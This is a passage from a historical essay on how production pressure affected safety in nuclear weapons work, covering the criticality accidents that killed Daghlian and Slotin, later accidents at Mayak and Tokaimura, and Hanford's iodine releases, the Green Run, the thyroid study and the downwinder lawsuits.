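ACHRE nevertheless judged the plutonium injections unethical. In 1974 government investigators examined the charts of 16 of the patients and found a record of consent in only one, from 1947. ACHRE concluded that the doctors had used the patients as a mere means to others' ends and had deceived them. It argued that secrecy might have justified withholding the name of the substance, but not hiding the experiment itself. One ACHRE member disagreed with the committee's reading of the evidence. Hecker (1995), then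 the director of Los Alamos, accepted that the patients had been wronged but pleaded that the pressure for data had been "enormous and immediate".

That defence applies only to the first three patients, because the other 15 were injected after Japan had surrendered. It is weak even for those three, because asking for consent would have taken very little time. Months earlier, Rochester doctors in the same project had given polonium to five patients who reportedly volunteered after hearing a general description of the problem. In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that replaced the Manhattan Project, reviewed a report on the plutonium injections. One of its officers warned that publication could bring a "devastating lawsuit", and the agency chose to keep the report secret.

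### Ordinary accidents and the Philadelphia Navy Yard

Between January 1943 and June 1945, the Manhattan Project recorded 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, a rate about 62 per cent below that of private industry, and the National Safety Council gave it an award. These figures count harm that was obvious at the time. They would exclude any cancers that appeared decades later and any illness among people downwind of Hanford's stacks.

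Many of the hazards were chemical or mechanical. In 1944 Groves wanted another uranium-enrichment plant at Oak Ridge within about three months, and sent soldiers to train at a Navy pilot plant in Philadelphia that used the same method. On 2 September three men there were clearing a blocked tube when a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded. The blast broke nearby steam pipes, and the steam reacted with the escaping uranium hexafluoride to form hydrofluoric acid. Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs died of their burns. Arnold Kramish, a soldier working with them, survived, and others were hurt. Investigators blamed the cylinder, which was steel with a nickel lining because the Army's own project had priority for solid nickel. Groves moved the training to Oak Ridge and went ahead with the plant.

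### DuPont's extra fuel channels

The same month, DuPont's caution saved the project a great deal of time. The Chicago physicists had designed Hanford's reactors with 1,500 fuel channels. DuPont's engineers, who were used to leaving room for error when building plants from untested calculations, put in 2,004. Some of the physicists thought the extra 504 were a waste of time and money.

On 27 September 1944, a few hours after the first reactor began running at significant power, its output started to fall, and by evening it had shut itself down. The operators restarted it the next day, and its output fell again. The cause was xenon-135, which forms within hours from a fission product and strongly absorbs neutrons. As the xenon built up, *k* fell below 1 and the chain reaction could not sustain itself. After the shutdown the xenon decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reactor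 could run again. Earlier reactors had not operated at high enough power to make the effect obvious.

More fuel would supply enough neutrons to outweigh the loss, and DuPont's reactor already had room for it. By the end of December workers had loaded all 2,004 channels. With only 1,500, the company would probably have had to rebuild the reactor, which would have taken months. The extra channels were a safety margin, though they guarded against failure to produce plutonium rather than injury.

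### Who could stop the work

DuPont got its margin because it controlled construction and because Groves wanted a working reactor at least as much as the company did. Hempelmann's position was weaker because he answered to Oppenheimer, who was also responsible for delivering the bomb. In May 1944 the metallurgist Ted Magel lifted the lid of a crucible of plutonium without his respirator on, and his nose swab read 11,372 counts a minute. The safety committee told him to follow the rules, and he kept working with plutonium until he left that August.

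The urine test gave health staff more power because they could compare its result with a limit fixed in advance. It also helped keep work on schedule, because staff could remove one man and leave the operation running. Moss and Eckhardt explain that the laboratory could not keep taking skilled people off urgent work on a guess. The purification group's output rose from 4.9 kilograms in May 1945 to 9.2 in August. Staff had no comparable measure for deciding when to close a room, and closing the recovery laboratories would have stopped work on the bomb. Los Alamos moved its plutonium work into much better facilities in September 1946, a year after the war ended.

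Production could still put pressure on exposure limits in peacetime. In September 1949, experts from the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to cut the plutonium limit to 0.1 micrograms because animal tests suggested that plutonium was up to fifteen times more toxic than radium. Langham wrote to Shields Warren, the Atomic Energy Commission's medical chief, that the lower limit could seriously reduce Los Alamos's efficiency and add millions of dollars to the cost of its new buildings. He also had scientific objections, and he accepted that the laboratory should stop work if its staff's safety required it. Four days later, in January 1950, Warren met Langham and three other scientists in Washington and authorised 0.5 micrograms. They kept no minutes, so it is impossible to tell how much cost influenced the decision.

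## Hand-run experiments and criticality accidents

To design a plutonium bomb, physicists at Los Alamos needed to know how much metal would sustain a chain reaction and how much a reflector would reduce that amount. They could not yet calculate this accurately, so they measured it by hand, stacking reflecting material around a core until the core was almost critical. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin both died after such experiments, which they performed nine months apart with the same core.

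### How the experiment worked

The core was a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium about nine centimetres across, made in two halves and thinly coated with nickel. By itself it could not sustain a chain reaction. The experimenter placed a neutron source near it and set up counters. Each neutron from the source started a chain of fissions that soon died out. On average a chain contained 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including the first: 10 if *k* was 0.9, 20 if it was 0.95 and 100 if it was 0.99.

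The experimenter added a piece of reflector, waited for the neutron count to settle and added another. After each step he could plot 1 divided by the count against the amount of reflector. The points fall towards zero as the assembly nears criticality, so extending the line to zero shows roughly how much more reflector would make the assembly critical.

Just past the critical state, a person still has time to lift a piece away. About 2 in every 1,000 neutrons from plutonium come out late, some of them many seconds after the fission, and the reaction grows slowly while it depends on them. If the other neutrons, which come out at once, can sustain the reaction by themselves, the assembly is "prompt critical". In later accidents with uranium metal, McLaughlin and colleagues report, the power grew 2.7-fold every five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second). A microsecond is to a second about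 what a second is to ten days (Richard Malenfant, in *Criticality Safety*).

A brick that slips five centimetres lands in a tenth of a second, sooner than most people can react. The resulting burst of radiation ends by itself as the hot metal expands, but if the pieces stay in place, the reaction can continue at a lower level. Separating them quickly can therefore reduce the dose but cannot prevent the burst.

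### The dragon experiment

A bomb needs a chain reaction that runs on prompt neutrons alone, and in late 1944 nobody had produced one. Otto Frisch, an Austrian-born physicist on the British team, proposed producing one for an instant. Richard Feynman, who was on the committee that reviewed the plan, said it was like tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon.

Frisch's group stacked small cubes of enriched uranium hydride and plastic, leaving a hole down the middle, and dropped a slug of the same material through the hole. The assembly was prompt critical only while the slug passed the centre, for between a thousandth and a hundredth of a second, depending on the account, before gravity carried the slug out. In *Critical Assemblies* (2021), Frisch recalls that they built the machine in a few weeks. They still made an elaborate holder that let the operator release the slug only after a series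 of checks, because the greatest danger was that the slug would fall too early.

The first prompt-critical drop, on 18 January 1945, warmed the material by a thousandth of a degree. The group made the bursts steadily larger until 11 February, when a burst of about 6 million billion fissions made the cubes blister and swell. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, nobody received any radiation from that burst. Malenfant says the slug stuck in two bursts and people received about 25 rad.

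A more dangerous experiment followed on 6 June 1945. Physicists put 35.4 kilograms of enriched uranium, in half-inch cubes, into a plastic box and ran water into the tank around it. They did not know the box leaked. Water seeped between the cubes and slowed the neutrons, and the uranium went critical before the water had covered the box. The setup had no emergency shutdown device, and the inlet and drain valves were fifteen feet apart. The reaction lasted five or ten seconds and produced 30 to 40 million billion fissions. Three people received significant doses.

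The two main Los Alamos reviews each count four accidents up to May 1946, but their lists differ. McLaughlin and colleagues list the dragon's last burst, the uranium cubes, and the accidents that killed Daghlian and Slotin. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, leaves out the uranium cubes, counts two dragon bursts, and dates all four accidents between July 1945 and May 1946. The July date must be a mistake, since Malenfant's later talk places the dragon in the preceding winter. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) explains that people now class the dragon's final burst as an accident because it was larger than expected and visibly changed the material. The combined total is four accidents, or five if both oversized dragon bursts count.

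### Two deaths from one core

On 21 August 1945 Daghlian, who was 24, was working alone at night to finish an experiment from earlier that day. He was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks, each weighing 4.4 kilograms, around the plutonium core. As he held the last brick over the stack, the counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew his hand back, the brick slipped and fell on the centre. While instinctively pushing it off with his other hand, he noticed a blue glow about two inches deep around the assembly.

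The accident produced about 10¹⁶ fissions. Daghlian received about 510 rem (5.1 sieverts) and died 28 days later. An Army guard who had no part in the experiment received about 50 rem.

Frisch recalled that Daghlian was breaking the rules by working alone, but Malenfant lists a ban on solo work among the changes made after the accident. Perhaps the laboratory turned an informal rule into a formal one. It continued to assemble near-critical cores by hand.

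Slotin, who had taken over the critical-assembly group when Frisch left, was already known for taking risks. According to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), he once spent part of a weekend at Oak Ridge swimming in a reactor pool to repair an experiment so that work could go ahead on Monday. Slotin told Frisch that Enrico Fermi, who had led the building of the first reactor, had given him "perhaps an even chance to survive" the work, and Frisch thought the warning had shaken him.

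The best account of Slotin's accident is a memo that the physicist Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room, wrote a week later. On 21 May 1946, Schreiber and a colleague came to check parts for Operation Crossroads, the first nuclear tests after the war, due at Bikini Atoll that July. They had to wait about an hour while the group repeated some of the morning's measurements, because someone had left out a shell.

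Meanwhile Alvin Graves, who would be running experiments while Slotin was away, asked him to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin first said he did not have the right materials, then remembered that the plutonium cores were there for checking and said he would do one "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but would stay if Slotin took half an hour.

Slotin used two beryllium half-shells as the reflector. He lowered the upper one over the core with his left hand, his thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of the upper shell rested on the lower shell and the other on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shells closed. Schreiber, who had gone back to his own work, turned at a noise or movement, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw the upper shell off.

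Slotin's accident produced about 3 million billion fissions, fewer than Daghlian's. But Slotin had been leaning over the core, and he received about 2,100 rem. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem. Philip Morrison, a physicist close to the case, estimated at the time that Slotin's average dose was only about 800 rem, with two or three times as much to his abdomen. Either dose would very probably have killed him, and he died nine days after the accident.

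Schreiber did not think Slotin was criminally negligent, because the counters were running, there were wedges to stop the shell from dropping, and enough people were watching who, "by their silence, agreed" to the procedure. He thought almost everyone there shared the responsibility equally, because they knew enough to object. The wedges are a weak point in this defence, since Wellerstein (2016) reports in *The blue flash* that Slotin took one out just before the slip. In a letter published in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, Morrison called the test the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment". Malenfant blames the managers for not putting effective controls in place after the earlier accidents.

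### Was the war to blame?

Both fatal accidents happened after the wartime race had ended. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, six days before Daghlian's accident.

The core itself was made in haste. It was meant for a third bomb, which Groves expected to be ready to drop soon after 17 August. One of the scientists who cast it remembered working for 24 hours without a break (Wellerstein, 2013, *The Third Core's Revenge*). The laboratory kept making cores after Japan announced its surrender, and a schedule dated 30 August had workers pressing another plutonium half-sphere the next day. But none of the accounts gives a reason why Daghlian had to finish that night, and his measurement could not have affected the war.

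Slotin's accident happened during the core's final check before Crossroads, when he was about to leave for Bikini and then for a job in Chicago. Wellerstein suspects that the demonstration was more hurried than usual because it was squeezed in among other tasks, though he calls this speculation. The tests did not depend on the demonstration, so it could have been skipped. There was also time for it, since a half-hour demonstration was short compared with the week by which the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, postponed a shipment of material to Bikini after the accident so that his staff could recover. The core never went to Bikini, and Los Alamos later melted it down for reuse.

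Los Alamos began with hand methods because its leaders did not think they had time during the war to build a remote-controlled laboratory. Hand assembly continued for nine months after a death, though, and habit explains that better than the war does. Both men had done similar work before, and Schreiber had assumed that Slotin knew how far he could safely go.

Two Soviet and Russian accidents also suggest that criticality accidents can happen without the pressure of a race. In April 1968, two specialists at the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 stayed after work on a Friday to build a second assembly. They had added a plastic sphere, whose effect they underestimated, and had left the lower reflector in the wrong position. Both men died. Investigators blamed overconfidence and haste, but the men were hurrying because they had theatre tickets for that evening, not because of competition with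 the Americans. In 1997, an experimenter at Sarov, another weapons laboratory, died after working alone from notes in which he had written a dimension as 265 millimetres instead of 205.

### Moving the people away

After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos suspended all hand assembly until it had a laboratory for doing the work by remote control. The laboratory opened in 1947, with its control room a quarter of a mile away. Schreiber had warned that distance would not be enough. He wrote that Slotin had been the "safety device" in the accident, and that an assembly with nobody beside it might explode unless it had a fast shutdown device.

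Schreiber also wanted several responsible people to see each plan in advance, with any one of them able to veto it. Observers would have the job of stopping anything that looked dangerous, and he suggested that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job. He doubted that new rules would do much by themselves, because Slotin's group had nominally followed the existing ones.

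The mistakes continued. In 1952 two people independently made the same calculation error, and the staff assembled too much uranium. In 1957 a uranium assembly called Lady Godiva produced a burst of 120 million billion fissions, 40 times as many as in Slotin's accident. The burst warped the metal and wrecked the machine. Nobody received a significant dose in either accident.

### Accidents in the processing plants

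Workers in the plants that purified uranium and plutonium had no such distance to protect them, and they usually had no expertise in criticality. The 22 known accidents in these plants were sharply clustered in time, according to the dates McLaughlin and colleagues give.

| Years | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
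| 1957–65 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1966–99 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fifteen of the 22 accidents happened in a nine-year period. McLaughlin and colleagues give a later rate of about one every ten years, which fits the Soviet Union and Russia. The later rate for all four countries together was about one every five or six years.

The first happened at Mayak on Sunday, 15 March 1953. The plant stored plutonium solution between processing steps in 15 steel vessels, each 40 centimetres wide and 32 high. It had added eight of them because the first seven could not hold all the solution it was producing. The rules allowed no more than 500 grams of plutonium in a vessel, and three of the first seven, numbers 2, 4 and 6, had to stay empty so that neutrons from one vessel would not set off a chain reaction in another. But workers were using 2 and 4, and three vessels held more than the limit.

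More solution was due that day, so the shift planned to make room by moving the contents of vessels 2 and 4 into vessel 18, which was empty according to the log. But somebody had already poured solution from vessel 1 into vessel 18 without recording it.

| Contents of vessel 18 | Litres | Plutonium (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| From vessel 2 | 10 | 58 |
| From vessel 4 | 16 | 566 |
| Total that the operators expected | 26 | 624 |
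| Unrecorded, from vessel 1 | 5 | 224 |
| Actual total | 31 | 848 |
| Needed to go critical | 30 | 825 |

The planned total already exceeded the limit but would not have gone critical. The unrecorded five litres took it just over the critical threshold. The operator beside the vessel saw the solution foam and felt that it was hot. He and his colleague had no training in criticality, so they moved the solution back, diluted it, finished their shift and told nobody. Two days later the operator became very ill. He had received about 1,000 rad and lost both legs, but he lived for another 35 years. His colleague received about 100 rad.

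The plant had more solution than its vessels could safely hold and set aside rules to make room for it, which seems to reflect pressure for output. But the investigators never found out who made the unrecorded transfer, or why. It is also impossible to separate haste from ignorance here, since operators who did not know why the limits existed had little reason to respect them.

### Wide vessels and narrow ones

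The most reliable protection against accidents like this is a vessel so narrow or flat that no amount of solution in it can go critical. Engineers call such a shape "favourable geometry". It reduces output because each vessel holds less and needs more pipes, valves and cleaning.

When an operator at Los Alamos died in the tank accident described earlier, in December 1958, the laboratory was already planning to replace its large process vessels with pipes six inches wide and ten feet long. Eighteen of these pipes would hold about as much as the 1,000-litre tank. A safety committee had reviewed the plutonium area about a month before the accident. The new equipment would take another six to eight months, and the laboratory accepted the wait because written limits on the plutonium had worked for more than seven years. After the death, it installed the pipes and reopened about six weeks later.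 It could evidently have installed them sooner, although a stopped plant is easier to refit than a running one.

Mayak took longer to change. In early 1957 it replaced the mechanical cleaning of some uranium vessels with a simple acid rinse, to reduce worker contamination and lost time. Two months later, more than three kilograms of uranium-235 had collected in one vessel, although the limit was 800 grams of uranium per batch. The vessel went critical and killed an operator. The plant resumed the work within days.

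Mayak then set up its own experiments to measure how much solution its vessels could safely hold. On 2 January 1958, after one of these experiments, four workers tired of draining the solution into small bottles, as the rules required. Three of them unbolted the vessel and lifted it to pour out the rest. The solution changed shape as it moved, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it. All three died within a week, and the fourth, standing two and a half metres away, later went blind. Mayak closed down the experiment, which had been its best means of finding out what was safe.

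Soviet plants were late to replace their vessels, and the work was more than 95 per cent complete by 1968. One Mayak plant replaced about 94 per cent of its equipment only in the two or three years after an accident in December 1965. In December 1968 another Mayak shift broke the rules by collecting plutonium solution in an improvised 60-litre vessel, which went critical. The shift supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving him alone, went back in and apparently tried to empty the vessel. This set off a larger burst, which killed him. McLaughlin and colleagues think that at least one of the deaths was caused by a supervisor's eagerness to correct a problem before managers found out, and they advise plants to encourage staff to report mistakes instead of punishing staff for them.

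### Tokaimura

Accounts of two later accidents explicitly mention pressure for output. In 1978, an operator hurrying to move plutonium ingots at a plant in Siberia broke the rules by asking a colleague to help. Between them they put four ingots into a container meant for one, and the operator lost both hands and forearms.

The other accident happened in 1999 at Tokaimura in Japan, where the company JCO was preparing uranium for an experimental reactor. JCO's licence required workers to dissolve the uranium in a special vessel and store the solution in narrow columns. Under a company procedure, they dissolved it in steel buckets instead, which saved about an hour. The columns drained through a tap only ten centimetres above the floor, which made filling the shipping bottles awkward, so the workers poured the solution into a wide tank intended for another step.

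The limit was 2.4 kilograms of uranium at a time. On 30 September they were pouring in the seventh batch when the tank went critical. Water in a jacket around the tank reflected neutrons back into it, which kept the reaction going for almost 20 hours, until teams of workers took turns opening a pipe to drain the jacket. Two of the three men died, 82 and 210 days later. The town's mayor asked people living within 350 metres to leave. None of these residents received more than 25 millisieverts, and about 90 per cent received less than 5.

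McLaughlin and colleagues list JCO's pressure to work more efficiently among the likely causes of the accident. They also list a poor understanding of criticality throughout the company, and a belief, shared by the regulators and written into the licence, that such an accident was not credible. JCO had no criticality alarm, and other nuclear sites nearby had to supply the experts and the neutron detectors.

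## Shorter cooling times and the iodine releases at Hanford

Iodine from Hanford's stacks reached farms and towns many miles away, whereas a criticality accident mostly harms the people beside the vessel. The amount of iodine that escaped depended mainly on how long the plant let its fuel cool.

In a reactor that has run steadily for several weeks, new iodine-131 forms as fast as the old iodine decays. In Hanford's early reactors, the amount levelled off at about 24,200 curies per ton of uranium, according to Heeb's *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 through 1947* (1993). Once workers push the fuel out, no more iodine forms, and the amount halves every eight days.

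| Days of cooling | Iodine-131 left | Curies left per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 15,700 |
| 16 | 25% | 6,100 |
| 32 | 6% | 1,500 |
| 60 | 0.6% | 140 |
| 90 | 0.04% | 10 |
| 180 | 0.00002% | less than 0.01 |

### What the operating records show

Heeb worked for the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction project, which the Department of Energy began in 1987 to estimate how much radiation the public had received. The daily logs recorded each reactor's power, which determines how much iodine forms. Heeb used these logs and the separation plants' records to trace 1,929 batches of fuel from the reactor to the dissolving tank.

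| Period | Monthly average cooling (days) | Uranium dissolved (tons) | Iodine-131 released (curies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | 33 | 4 | 2,100 |
| 1945 | 36–53 | 617 | 555,100 |
| 1946 | 57–72 | 858 | 96,300 |
| 1947 | 61–99 | 640 | 31,800 |

In 1947 the plants dissolved slightly more uranium than in 1945 but released about a seventeenth as much iodine. Releases from 1944 to 1947 totalled about 685,000 curies. The Health Physics Society (2004) gives 740,000 curies for 1944 to 1957, so more than 90 per cent of the iodine escaped in about the first three years.

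Heeb's figures show that Hanford did not normally process its early fuel after only a few days of cooling, contrary to the National Research Council's statement. The fuel dissolved in 1945 would have held nearly ten million curies of iodine after five days. The release was so large even after five or six weeks of cooling because the fuel had contained so much iodine to begin with.

An earlier estimate by the same project, based on monthly averages, was 406,000 curies. Researchers then found plant records in storage showing that the average cooling time was 2.1 days shorter than they had thought, which by itself raised the estimate by 20 per cent. The rest of the increase came from a higher figure for the share of iodine that escaped, and from taking into account that the first fuel to leave the reactors came from their hottest parts.

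Heeb ran the calculation 100 times with slightly different inputs and got totals between 616,000 and 775,000 curies. The Council's reviewers, in *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, thought the work was thorough but noted that it did not use stack measurements. They suggested checking the results against iodine-129, which leaves the fuel in the same way but decays so slowly that it should still be measurable in the environment.

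### What a longer wait would have cost

Before Hanford opened, the Chicago scientists had already set a limit of one rad a day to the thyroid for people continuously exposed in the area, and they knew that longer cooling was the main way to reduce the iodine. But longer cooling often conflicted with government orders for more plutonium, according to *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008), an opinion by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court in a lawsuit over the releases.

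Longer cooling delays plutonium deliveries but does not reduce how much a plant makes. If Hanford had cooled its fuel for 90 days instead of 40, each delivery would have come 50 days later, but the rate of delivery would then have been the same. In the spring of 1945 those 50 days mattered a great deal to the project's leaders. The first kilograms reached Los Alamos in April, the bomb test was in July and the Nagasaki bomb fell on 9 August. With a 50-day delay, the war might have ended before the plutonium bomb was ready.

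That reason disappeared when Japan surrendered, yet the fuel dissolved in September had cooled for an average of 36 days, no longer than the fuel dissolved in July. The largest monthly release, 92,000 curies, came in October. By Heeb's monthly figures, about 60 per cent of the iodine released from 1944 to 1947 left the stacks after August 1945. If the storage basins had room for the extra fuel, 50 more days of cooling at that autumn's rate of work would have delayed about 35 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six bombs. Most of the release therefore served to build a peacetime stockpile somewhat sooner.

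Cooling times began to lengthen in January 1946. General Electric took over from DuPont that September. According to the Ninth Circuit, General Electric asked for longer cooling and the Atomic Energy Commission refused, but the court gives no date. The average cooling time rose from 61 days to 99 during the commission's first year, so the refusal either came later or did not last.

According to ACHRE, the commission's safety advisers concluded in this period that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". In 1948 the plant began installing scrubbers, which washed an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine out of the exhaust gas without delaying plutonium production. By 1949 daily releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak. Most of this reduction came from longer cooling, since the release in December 1947, before the scrubbers were installed, was already about 350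 times smaller than in October 1945.

Some easier precautions remained in place despite the rush. The stacks were 200 feet high, and from June 1945 the plants stopped dissolving fuel on the day shift because the weather was usually better for it at night. Both measures spread the iodine more thinly but did not reduce the amount released.

### From the stack to children's thyroids

Most of the dose came through milk, because a cow grazes a large area every day and takes in iodine from far more ground than a person would touch. The thyroid uses iodine to make hormones and absorbs the radioactive kind in the same way as the stable kind. Children received the highest doses because they drank a lot of milk and had small thyroids, in which the same amount of iodine gives a larger dose.

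Hanford's health staff did not know that milk was the main route of exposure, but they suspected that iodine was building up in livestock. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, toured farms with two security agents, posing as an agriculture official with a new instrument for testing animals' "health and vigor". When the farmers looked away, he held the probe over the animals' thyroids.

This makes Hanford better evidence about haste than the criticality accidents. Cooling times had more than doubled by the end of 1947, before anyone understood the danger of iodine in milk, so that discovery can't explain the increase. Growing concern about iodine in general may have contributed, but the end of the wartime rush is more likely the main cause.

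The dose reconstruction used four computer models to trace the iodine from its release to the people exposed. The first calculated hourly releases, and the second used wind records to estimate where the iodine landed. The third estimated how much of it got into food. The fourth combined this with a person's age, address and diet to estimate the dose to the thyroid.

### The Green Run

Hanford dissolved barely cooled fuel again in December 1949, this time to release more radioactive gas on purpose. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the US Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet plants were making. Such plants give off radioactive gases that aircraft might be able to detect. But on three test flights over Hanford earlier that year, instruments had stopped detecting the gases within two miles because the plant now released so little. In October the Air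 Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric agreed to release more.

On the night of 2 December workers turned off the scrubbers and dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. Each ton held about 900 times as much iodine as a ton of normally cooled fuel, and without scrubbers about ten times as much of it could escape. The test became known as the Green Run because barely cooled fuel was called "green".

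The Green Run released about 7,800 curies of iodine-131 in about 12 hours, according to the GAO fact sheet *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993). The planners had predicted 4,000 curies, and a later recalculation put the release at 11,000. It was probably Hanford's largest release in a single day, but it was only 1 or 2 per cent of the amount released from 1944 to 1947.

The plan called for dry weather, a light wind from the west or south-west, and a layer of warm air above to hold the gases aloft. Instead the wind shifted and blew some of the gas over towns, and much of it stayed near the plant for several days. Vegetation in some places had up to 400 times as much iodine as Hanford's permanent limit then allowed, and some animals' thyroids had 80 times the limit.

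Accounts differ on who decided to go ahead. Jack Healy of Hanford's health division said that he had, and recalled no pressure from the Air Force. Another official told GAO that the commission had not wanted to proceed and the Air Force had overruled it. The fuel was losing half its iodine every eight days, which was a reason to hurry even without an order, but neither account gives this as the explanation.

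An aircraft detected gases from the Green Run more than 100 miles away. Yet ACHRE found no mention of the test in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work, and a 1952 review of intelligence methods mentioned it only in a list of occasions when a particular instrument was used. Herbert Parker, by then Hanford's manager, called the risk "negligible" but wrote that his health staff would resist a repeat. Nobody warned the neighbours, who could have stayed indoors or changed what they ate. They learned of the test only after the government released Hanford's records in 1986.

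### The thyroid study

To find out whether the iodine had made people ill, researchers from the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center and the University of Washington sampled people born from 1940 to 1946 to mothers living in seven counties of eastern Washington. They estimated each person's thyroid dose from where they had lived and how much milk they had drunk. Doctors then checked 3,440 of them for thyroid disease with a physical examination and ultrasound.

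People with higher iodine doses did not have more thyroid cancer, benign nodules or underactive thyroids, as they should have if the iodine had caused much disease. Researchers found death certificates for 504 of the 527 people in the original sample who had died, and none listed thyroid disease as a cause. The *HTDS Guide* from the CDC, the federal public health agency that oversaw the study, concludes that any added risk is probably too small to observe.

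A small effect could escape notice. *Thyroid Cancer after Exposure to Radioiodine in Childhood and Adolescence* (2019), a study of the Chernobyl accident, found that a thyroid dose of one gray multiplied the odds of thyroid cancer by 3.3, with a likely range of 2.0 to 5.9. If the risk rises in proportion to dose, 0.1 gray would raise the odds by about 23 per cent and 0.2 gray by 47 per cent.

If one in 200 of the Hanford group, or 17 people, would have had thyroid cancer without the iodine, the iodine would add about four cases at an average dose of 0.1 gray and about eight at 0.2 gray. Chance alone often moves a count of 17 up or down by four. Comparing people with high and low doses makes an effect easier to detect, but the study could easily have missed four extra cases and might have missed eight.

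The study's main weakness is its dose estimates, which depended on what people remembered about their own or their children's diets some forty or fifty years earlier. Random errors in these memories blur the difference between people with high and low doses, which makes a real effect look smaller. The researchers allowed for this in their statistics. They also compared people by address and by milk consumption instead of estimated dose and still found no effect, though these comparisons relied partly on the same memories.

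CDC considers the closest comparison to be a study of people exposed as children in Utah to fallout from Nevada bomb tests. It found more thyroid tumours when cancers and some benign nodules were counted together, but no clear increase in cancer alone. A 2006 reanalysis of the data also found raised risks. The Utah children received their doses over a shorter time than the Hanford children, and probably also from other radioactive iodines and external radiation. The Utah and Chernobyl results both suggest that iodine-131 harms children's thyroids, so Hanford's iodine most likely caused some disease, but too little for the Hanford study to detect.

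### The downwinders' lawsuits

In 1990 the reconstruction project published its first dose estimates, and thousands of people who had lived downwind of Hanford sued the companies that had run the site. The companies replied that they had followed government orders and kept releases within government limits. The courts rejected both defences and ruled that making plutonium was so dangerous that the companies were liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove only that the iodine had caused their illnesses, and no jury had to decide whether the short cooling times were justified.

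Plaintiffs found it very hard to prove that iodine from Hanford had caused their thyroid disease. Studies had established a link only at doses of 100 rad or more. None of the plaintiffs who went to trial had received that much, and many had received less than 40. To estimate what the other claims were worth, the two sides chose 12 test cases, six of which reached a jury in 2005. Two people with thyroid cancer won $227,508 and $317,251, and three people with underactive thyroids lost.

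The jury could not reach a verdict on the claim of Shannon Rhodes, who had drunk milk from her family's cows in the mid-1940s. Her doctors believed her thyroid cancer had spread to her lungs. She lost a second trial that November. By then the government had spent $100 million on the companies' legal defence, according to Fox News (2015). The Department of Energy (DOE) could direct that defence and had to pay for it, according to the department's summary of its litigation (DOE, 2008).

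In 2008 the Ninth Circuit ruled that errors in handling evidence had affected three of the test cases, but it upheld the companies' liability. In 2011 the government offered settlements of $5,683 each to 139 people with underactive thyroids, according to Steele's *U.S. settles with some Hanford downwinders*. Spokane Public Radio's *Hanford 'Downwinders' Case Ends After Decades In Court* (2015) reported that by October 2015 the roughly 3,000 remaining plaintiffs had all settled or dropped their claims.

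The last large group of claimants settled for undisclosed amounts, which the government was expected to pay. The estate of Frieda Seaman then came forward with one more claim, which its lawyer had first filed in 1988. The judge dismissed it and closed the case, writing that "the cost alone is staggering", according to WC Monitor.

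## Postponed waste storage and the 1957 explosion at Mayak

A plutonium plant can meet its production target without solving the problem of its liquid waste, whether it puts the waste in a river, a lake or a tank. Pouring waste into a river is cheapest but exposes people at once. Tanks are much safer, and storage gives the short-lived radioactive substances time to decay. But a tank needs cooling, instruments and repairs for as long as the waste gives off heat, and every month of production takes up more space. When the tanks are full, managers have to build more, slow production or release some of the waste. The Soviet plant at Mayak put its waste first in a river, then in a lake and then in tanks, all in about four years.

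### The first reactor

Construction began in November 1945. Cochran, Norris and Suokko (1993), in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*, write that some 70,000 prisoners from 12 labour camps reportedly built the complex, which was apparently modelled on Hanford. The first reactor started in June 1948, several months after the project's deadline for a bomb. It worked much like Hanford's reactors, with uranium slugs in water-cooled aluminium tubes.

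The reactor's tubes soon corroded and leaked, and in January 1949 managers shut it down to replace them. Workers first had to remove the fuel slugs, which normally dropped from the bottom of the reactor into a basin of water that shielded the workers. But the drop would have damaged many of the slugs, and the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a second load. So workers pulled the slugs up by hand into the hall above the reactor, where others checked them and set aside the good ones for reuse. They handled about 39,000 in just over a month. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project's scientific work, inspected slugs himself. Efim Slavsky, then the plant's chief engineer, later recalled that Kurchatov might have died if he had stayed to sort them all.

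The reactor restarted in March, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August. The effect of schedule pressure is fairly clear here. The managers rejected a safer way to unload the fuel because it meant waiting for more uranium.

From 1948 the Soviet limit for workers was the same as the Manhattan Project's, about 30 rem a year, but figures that Soviet officials released around 1990 put reactor workers' average dose in 1949 at about 94 rem. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, report that doctors diagnosed several hundred Mayak workers with chronic radiation sickness, which they linked to doses of around 0.5 to 1 gray a year. Its main sign was poor production of blood cells, often with nervous and immune disorders and low blood pressure. Patients usually recovered once they stopped working with radiation.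 Scientists elsewhere did not agree on the symptoms.

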